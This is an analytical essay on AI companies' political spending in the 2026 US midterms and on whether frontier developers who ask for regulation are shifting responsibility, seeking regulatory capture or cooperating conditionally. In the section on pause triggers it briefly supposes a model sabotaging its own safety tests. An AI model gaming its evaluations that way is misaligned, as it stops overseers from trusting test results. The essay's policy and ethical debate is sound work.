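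### Leading the Future and OpenAI's president

Since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, groups called super PACs have been able to raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections, though they must name their donors. Some nonprofits, often called "dark money" groups, don't have to name theirs, but politics isn't supposed to be their main activity. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to both kinds of group before the midterms. That total combines company money with personal money, and the two are quite different as evidence of what a company wants.

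Leading the Future is the largest network favoring lighter regulation. It launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing, according to Fortune (2025), and it supports candidates from both parties who want national rules in place of state ones. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a large stake in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million of their own money, about a third of the nearly $76 million that Inc. (2026) reports the main super PAC had raised by the end of June.

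OpenAI tried to distance itself from Leading the Future on 1 June. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* quotes the company's statement that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI". But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among those who advised on creating the group. OpenAI's president was also funding it, so although the group's views aren't necessarily OpenAI's, the two were less separate than the statement suggested.

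Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV Profit, says that the group spent $8 million to defeat him. A rival network, Public First, spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice as much. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, described Bores as "buried by Big Tech's coffers", but unless other opponents also spent heavily, he probably didn't lose because of money alone.

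Brockman was helping to pay for a campaign against Bores, the author of a law that OpenAI had welcomed. Bores had also sponsored the stronger version of the law, which included a power to block releases, and Leading the Future may have been trying to discourage other legislators from proposing one like it. Many OpenAI staff supported Bores. Inc. reported that people who gave OpenAI as their employer donated about $220,000 directly to him and two other authors of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado.

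### Anthropic's $20 million, and Meta's own committees

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports stricter AI rules and sends money to three super PACs. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described the gift as money for election campaigns, as did most news coverage. Months later, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the donation to influence federal elections. The money was for educating the public about AI policy.

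This restriction may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's $20 million could still have made more election spending possible. Nonprofits like Public First Action usually have to keep election work below half of their spending. If the group spent Anthropic's money on education, it could spend nearly $20 million from other donors on elections and stay within the limit.

Some Anthropic employees funded election spending themselves. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported Amodei's donation in July, and Jan Leike, an alignment lead at the company, also gave to the super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from other donors, whom it would not name, and found this hard to reconcile with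 the group's campaign for transparency from AI companies.

In 2025 Meta set up two election committees, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California and the American Technology Excellence Project, and committed tens of millions of dollars to support state candidates who favour lighter rules for AI. Because this was company money, it is better evidence of what Meta wants than Brockman's donations are of what OpenAI wants. Meta was also spending where it could make the most difference, since every binding American law on frontier models so far has come from a state.

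### What happened in November

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules |
| Money from a frontier developer | None, according to OpenAI | $20 million from Anthropic, not for federal elections |
| Executives' own money | $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman | $1 million from Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
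| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled on 7 November | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future won a larger share of its races mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It did badly where the result was in doubt. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Bloomberg put the network's spending on her at more than $4.1 million. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that two Republican House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost after the network spent over $500,000 on each.

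Public First backed fewer candidates, but some of them won seats that could matter for frontier AI. It helped elect Rutinel and Wiener to the House, where Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will now be able to propose a federal bill.

Even the winners may not support the policies their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Voters may have influenced them more than donors did, since two-thirds of respondents to NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

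A count of wins also leaves out the main advantage of regulation's opponents. Leading the Future only needs enough allies to block a bill at one stage, while Public First needs the bill to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto. A dollar spent against a law therefore achieves more than a dollar spent for one, and if alignment proves hard, blocking a law could be enough to leave every developer free to continue.

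Elon Musk, who owns xAI, spent far more than both networks combined. His election spending came to more than $445 million, according to Bloomberg. He has many other businesses and political causes, so it would be a mistake to treat this as spending on AI policy.

### Brockman's money and his signature

Brockman and Altman wrote OpenAI's 30 November statement, which proposed limits for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that they also called on other leading developers to promise never to build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control. A few months earlier, Brockman's money had been helping to defeat a legislator who wanted to restrain those developers.

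Brockman has explained his donations, but not how they fit with that statement. In December 2025 he wrote that the country had to work closely with the people building AI to "ensure AI is developed responsibly at home and that we remain globally competitive" (Business Insider, 2026). He and his wife had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future. By October 2026 he had told staff that he had no plans to pay the second half because the group had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

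That explanation concerns OpenAI's troubles, and he did not say he had come to disagree with the group. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) includes internal messages about the dispute. According to Emarat Al Youm's summary, employees had warned that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic. Staff pressure therefore got him to back down, which the company's public criticism of the group in June had not done.

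Somebody could sincerely hold both of Brockman's positions, that the industry should restrain itself and that New York should not regulate it. In its statement, OpenAI asks developers to agree on limits and gives governments no specific role, while Leading the Future objects mostly to state laws and says it wants a national framework. But if alignment proved hard and one developer refused the limits, only a law could stop that developer. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". To the extent that it succeeded, Brockman helped to weaken the legal fallback that his own proposal would need.

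### What Anthropic's owners stand to lose

Anthropic's political spending looks more consistent with its public statements, but it is tiny compared with what a long pause could cost. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. A delay that took 1% off the company's value of roughly $1.5 trillion would cost its owners $15 billion, 750 times as much. The donation is therefore very weak evidence about whether Anthropic would stop training if alignment proved too hard.

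Anthropic's stock-market listing in November gave it new reasons not to pause development, because investors who buy shares at the listing price expect rapid growth. Outside shareholders can't easily force the company to speed up, because the founders still largely control it. But the founders and many employees own shares too, so the people who would decide on a pause would also lose money from one.

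In its prospectus, Anthropic kept its call to pace frontier AI development separate from its own plans, so investors would have little ground for complaint if it never slowed down. It also disclosed the training delay, which gave them some warning that it might slow down again. The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the call, because it held up work on the company's most important product.

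Supporting regulation can also help a company commercially. A rule that slowed every developer equally would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, and might protect its lead. Its donation to Public First Action is consistent with a sincere fear of misaligned AI and with a wish to hold back competitors, and the company may well have both motives.

A company's political spending can show which issues it cares about, and sometimes which side it is on, as with Meta's committees. The drafts its lobbyists take to Congress would be better evidence of whether it wants a law that would bind it if alignment proves hard. The leading developer would be the first to reach any capability threshold, so it would be acting against its commercial interest if it lobbied for a regulator with the power to stop its next training run. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called for a regulator to have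 this power, and Anthropic could publish the text its lobbyists are promoting to show that they are asking for it too.

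## Does asking for rules shift responsibility away from the developers?

Some critics think developers who ask for rules are shifting their own responsibility to others, and others think they are trying to control the regulators. Defenders think an honest company would ask for rules if it couldn't succeed alone. Knowing why a developer asks doesn't settle whether it is acting responsibly. A company may ask for a good law out of self-interest, and even a sincere company may be wrong to keep building while it waits for one.

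### Passing the buck

David Sacks made the simplest version of the charge to CBS News in September 2026, saying "If you can't control it, then don't do it," according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. The argument's premises are that anyone who creates a serious danger for others must control it or stop creating it, and that asking a government or a rival for restraint doesn't control the danger. If both hold, a developer that can't align its models must stop building them, whatever anyone else does.

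Some of those most worried about AI agree with this, although Sacks thinks the fears have become "a panic". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped found the field of alignment, believes that superintelligence would cause human extinction by default and that survival depends on delaying it for as long as necessary. MIRI's Nate Soares has argued that the leading developers should pause their capabilities work, and that any one of them could do some good by pausing even if the others didn't.

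The AI safety advocate Harlan Stewart accused the industry of reversing the burden of proof by demanding definitive proof of disaster before changing course. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a post about an essay by Amodei. If Stewart is right, a developer can shift responsibility to others both for proving the danger and for acting on it.

None of this makes it wrong to ask for rules. Even a company that stopped building AI tomorrow would have good reason to ask for a law, because its rivals would continue. Amodei argued in November that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking in an episode about whether chip tracking, inspections and a US-China agreement could provide more time.

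The critics object to developers continuing to develop AI before there is a law, and asking for one doesn't make a developer any less responsible for that. If a chemical plant leaks because the inspectors never came, the inspectors share the blame, but the owner is just as responsible as before.

The developers' best reply is that the world would be in more danger if they stopped. Amodei says the idea behind Anthropic was that a careful company could lower the overall risk from AI. On this view, Anthropic is reducing a danger that others would have created anyway.

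Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, so he disagreed with the view that George should obviously take the job because the results would be better.

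Williams's view is hard to accept without limits. If George could prevent a war by taking the job, it would seem selfish to refuse just to avoid doing wrong himself. But the case for taking the job depends on George doing the research more slowly than his replacement would. A frontier developer can't do that for long, because it has to move about as fast as its rivals to stay at the frontier, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. The company would have to do enough good in other ways to make up for that acceleration. It also has a financial interest in concluding that it does, so outsiders should want evidence beyond its word.

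Anthropic's example may also count against it. In Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but argues that their worry makes things worse, because if even they are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

The argument that asking for rules shifts responsibility away from a developer applies only to systems the developer can't control. A developer can reasonably build systems it has good reason to think are safe while asking for a law about later ones, as long as it knows at what point it would stop.

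### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of harming start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

The argument is that large companies have a reason to ask for rules, and to exaggerate the dangers that justify them, because complying is harder for small companies. An audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $5 million audit would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 50% for one with $10 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that supports Sacks, contrasts audits with liability, which grows with what a company's products do. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*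 (2026) adds that a ten-person start-up couldn't staff a complex compliance programme.

Aidan Gomez makes a more careful version of the argument in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. He fears that a few approved AI evaluators would repeat the failures of the credit rating agencies. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission chose three firms whose credit ratings would count under its rules, and it never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. Companies paid these firms to rate their securities, and the firms gave top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities that later nearly brought down the world economy.

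Lawmakers can deal with much of the cost problem by exempting small companies. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied to Sacks in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. A company of ten people is unlikely to train a model with 10²⁶ computing operations, so California's threshold wouldn't affect it. But if computing keeps getting cheaper and the threshold stays the same, medium-sized companies will eventually cross it.

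Rules that slow AI development could even hurt the leading companies most. A post archived by The Code argues that slowing only the best models harms frontier developers' business and helps their challengers. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and has to wait 90 days before using its new model to build the next one. A challenger whose models fall below the rule's threshold doesn't have to wait, so it could close up to half the gap.

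According to a Townhall column, Meta is the competitor with the most to lose, because of its open models. But the column also reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic and OpenAI have never made an annual profit. Meta could therefore pay for audits more easily than either. A ban on releasing open models would hurt Meta much more than an audit requirement, so whether a rule favours Anthropic depends on what the rule requires.

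Another complaint in the column was that Amodei's September essay left out product liability. In November he wrote that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for that protection.

Sacks wants to rely on liability instead of an approval system. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict European product-liability rules start on 9 December. But no company could pay for the largest disasters. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, the law limits shareholders' losses on the assumption that somebody can insure, regulate or compensate for the harm a company does.

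The people who allege regulatory capture have interests too. Sacks, a venture capitalist, says he and his fund have sold most of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings, but tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* reports that the fund invested in an AI start-up in July 2025. Gomez competes with the companies he criticises. Their arguments may still be right. Amodei's may be too, since a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. According to Freedom Bunker, Sacks said in May 2025 that superintelligence growing beyond human control was a legitimate worry, though he thought people were hyping it without evidence.

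Sacks has proposed a fairly good test of the companies' motives. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to slow down without demanding their preferred rules in return. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By this standard, Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is some evidence against the charge. A company that failed the test might still be sincere, since fear of its rivals could be its reason for waiting for a law.

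### Why Dave Karpf doesn't trust the industry to police itself

The media scholar Dave Karpf has a different objection. Karpf wants the government to do more and believes Amodei means what he says, but he thinks commercial pressure predictably warps good intentions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way.

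Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators, who, unlike bank supervisors, have no government behind them. He also asks who would pay them, since he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who earned $80,000 for similar work would eventually apply to join the company. One who earned as much as the staff would probably depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares this to the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, whose checks failed to prevent a huge accounting fraud.

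The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture could lose about $200 million a year by upsetting the company it is supposed to assess. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, which avoids this problem. But the magazine points out that METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

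Amodei accepts part of Karpf's argument. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his November outline would make evaluators compulsory. Karpf's criticism therefore applies more to Anthropic's voluntary measures than to the law Amodei is asking for.

It still matters who writes that law. If a developer drafts the rules it defers to and pays the people who check compliance, it still makes most of the decision itself. A government could reduce this problem by charging every frontier developer a fee and using the money to pay evaluators salaries close to the industry's. It could also bar evaluators from working for a developer for a few years after they leave.

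### Honest conditional cooperation

Most people wouldn't call a rich person a hypocrite for voting for higher taxes on the rich without sending the government extra money in the meantime. If she alone paid an extra $50,000 a year, it would make almost no difference to the budget, but a law that made 100,000 people pay that much would raise $5 billion a year. She wants the law because it would achieve something she can't achieve by herself.

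Developers can make the same argument about slowing down. As in the assurance game described earlier, a developer could sincerely support a rule for everyone even if it doesn't follow that rule when others don't.

The philosopher Liam Murphy defended a similar idea in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He argued that when most people aren't doing their part to help others, we still owe our fair share, but don't have to sacrifice more than we would if everyone did theirs. If ten people should each give $100 to relieve a famine and nine give nothing, the tenth still owes $100, but doesn't have to give $1,000.

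This principle gives developers only a limited excuse, because a fair share is usually more than nothing. For example, a joint six-month slowdown might cost a developer $10 billion in delayed sales. Slowing down alone might cost it $5 billion a month, because customers would leave for rivals, so it would have done its share after two months. If a two-month slowdown by one company would do no good, Murphy's principle suggests that the company should make a similar sacrifice in a way that would help, such as paying for safety research.

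The comparison to taxes has a more serious problem. Murphy's principle is about helping people, and the taxpayer is only declining to help more than the law requires. A developer that trains a system it can't control may be endangering other people, which is much harder to excuse by pointing to what others do, just as other drivers being drunk doesn't excuse driving drunk.

The stakes are also far higher. With about eight billion people alive, a developer that raises the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point causes eight million deaths on average. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Common Dreams. That estimate is about AI in general. One developer's contribution would be smaller, but it could easily be more than a tenth of a percentage point.

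If a rival would create the same risk anyway, a developer would do less good by stopping. But the people exposed to that risk still haven't agreed to it, and each of five developers could point to the other four as a reason to continue. All five might then build the system without any of them accepting responsibility for it.

Conditional cooperation is a good defence for a developer that won't give up its position by holding back systems it has good reason to think safe, but a poor one for building a system that may itself cause a catastrophe. The developer must also be willing to cooperate when it gets the chance. A taxpayer who says she would gladly pay more if everyone did loses that excuse if she votes against every tax rise.

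### What a developer owes in the meantime

A developer that promises to stop if others do, or if the law requires it, is asking people to rely on that promise. It therefore has a duty to them to state what would trigger a pause, disclose its evidence, support the law it says it needs, prepare to pause, and have a fallback if no law comes. Only the fallback might require it to slow down before anyone else does, so competition is a poor excuse for neglecting the other four duties.

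The trigger is the evidence that would make the developer call for a halt and be ready to join one. If the developer doesn't specify a trigger, nobody can tell when the promise applies, and the developer can always decide that things aren't bad enough yet. To meet this duty, the developer would have to publish the trigger in advance, name the person who decides whether it has been met, and set a deadline for acting.

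A good trigger is an event that an outsider could recognise and that could happen before a catastrophe. For example, an independent evaluator might be unable to rule out that a model has sabotaged its own safety tests. Proof that alignment is impossible wouldn't be a good trigger, because it might never arrive, even if alignment is hard.

Disclosure matters because governments and rivals need evidence to decide whether to slow down, and the companies have most of it. Sacks, who then chaired the president's council of science advisers, wrote to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab." The public also has a claim to know about risks it never agreed to take. To meet this duty, a developer would have to report alarming results about its internal models as promptly as reassuring ones, give regulators any details too dangerous to publish, and let somebody outside the company decide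 what to withhold from the public.

If a developer carries on because there is no law, it has to help bring one about. Otherwise it benefits from an excuse it could help remove. The law it calls for also has to address the danger. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected that Amodei's June proposal didn't deal with catastrophic risks, since the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI and not just its deployment. Amodei's November outline covers training, but only in the United States.

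A developer that met this duty would give Gomez and Karpf less to criticize. It would publish the legislative text its lobbyists promote, and that text would let a regulator stop the developer's own training runs. It would publicly disagree with any trade group that opposed such a law on its behalf. It could still object to the details of a bill, but at some point it would have to accept a good law that others had written, even if the law cost it more than it cost its rivals.

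A company that promises to join a pause should prepare for one. If it couldn't afford to stop, it isn't in a position to make that promise, and it will be tempted to read the evidence too generously. Common Dreams says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. The part it can't cancel comes to roughly $41 billion a year. Mowshowitz's estimate of the company's total commitments, mentioned earlier, was higher. These contracts don't rule out a pause in training, because Anthropic could use the computers to run existing models or do safety research, but it would have to keep earning enough to pay for them.

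A well-prepared developer would have contracts that let it postpone purchases and enough cash to get through a long pause. It would also have a written plan for which work would stop, which would continue and how outsiders could verify this. It could test the plan by rehearsing it for a week.

The fallback is what the developer will do if no law or agreement comes. Amodei compared political institutions dealing with AI to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Anyone who expects governments to be that slow needs a plan that doesn't depend on them. A developer would meet this duty by naming a date or a level of capability and saying what it would do alone if nobody had acted by then. The fallback could be as modest as Murphy's fair share for systems the developer had good reason to think safe, but it would have to be a promise not to build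 any system the developer thought might well cause a catastrophe.

A developer's promise to stop even without an agreement could make an agreement harder to reach. If rivals know the developer will stop anyway, they have less reason to join and can wait to take its customers. This is a good reason to keep some kinds of restraint conditional on rivals doing the same, especially where a developer that acted alone would mainly lose business. But a rival's refusal to cooperate doesn't justify building a system that might kill everyone, because it wouldn't make that system any safer.
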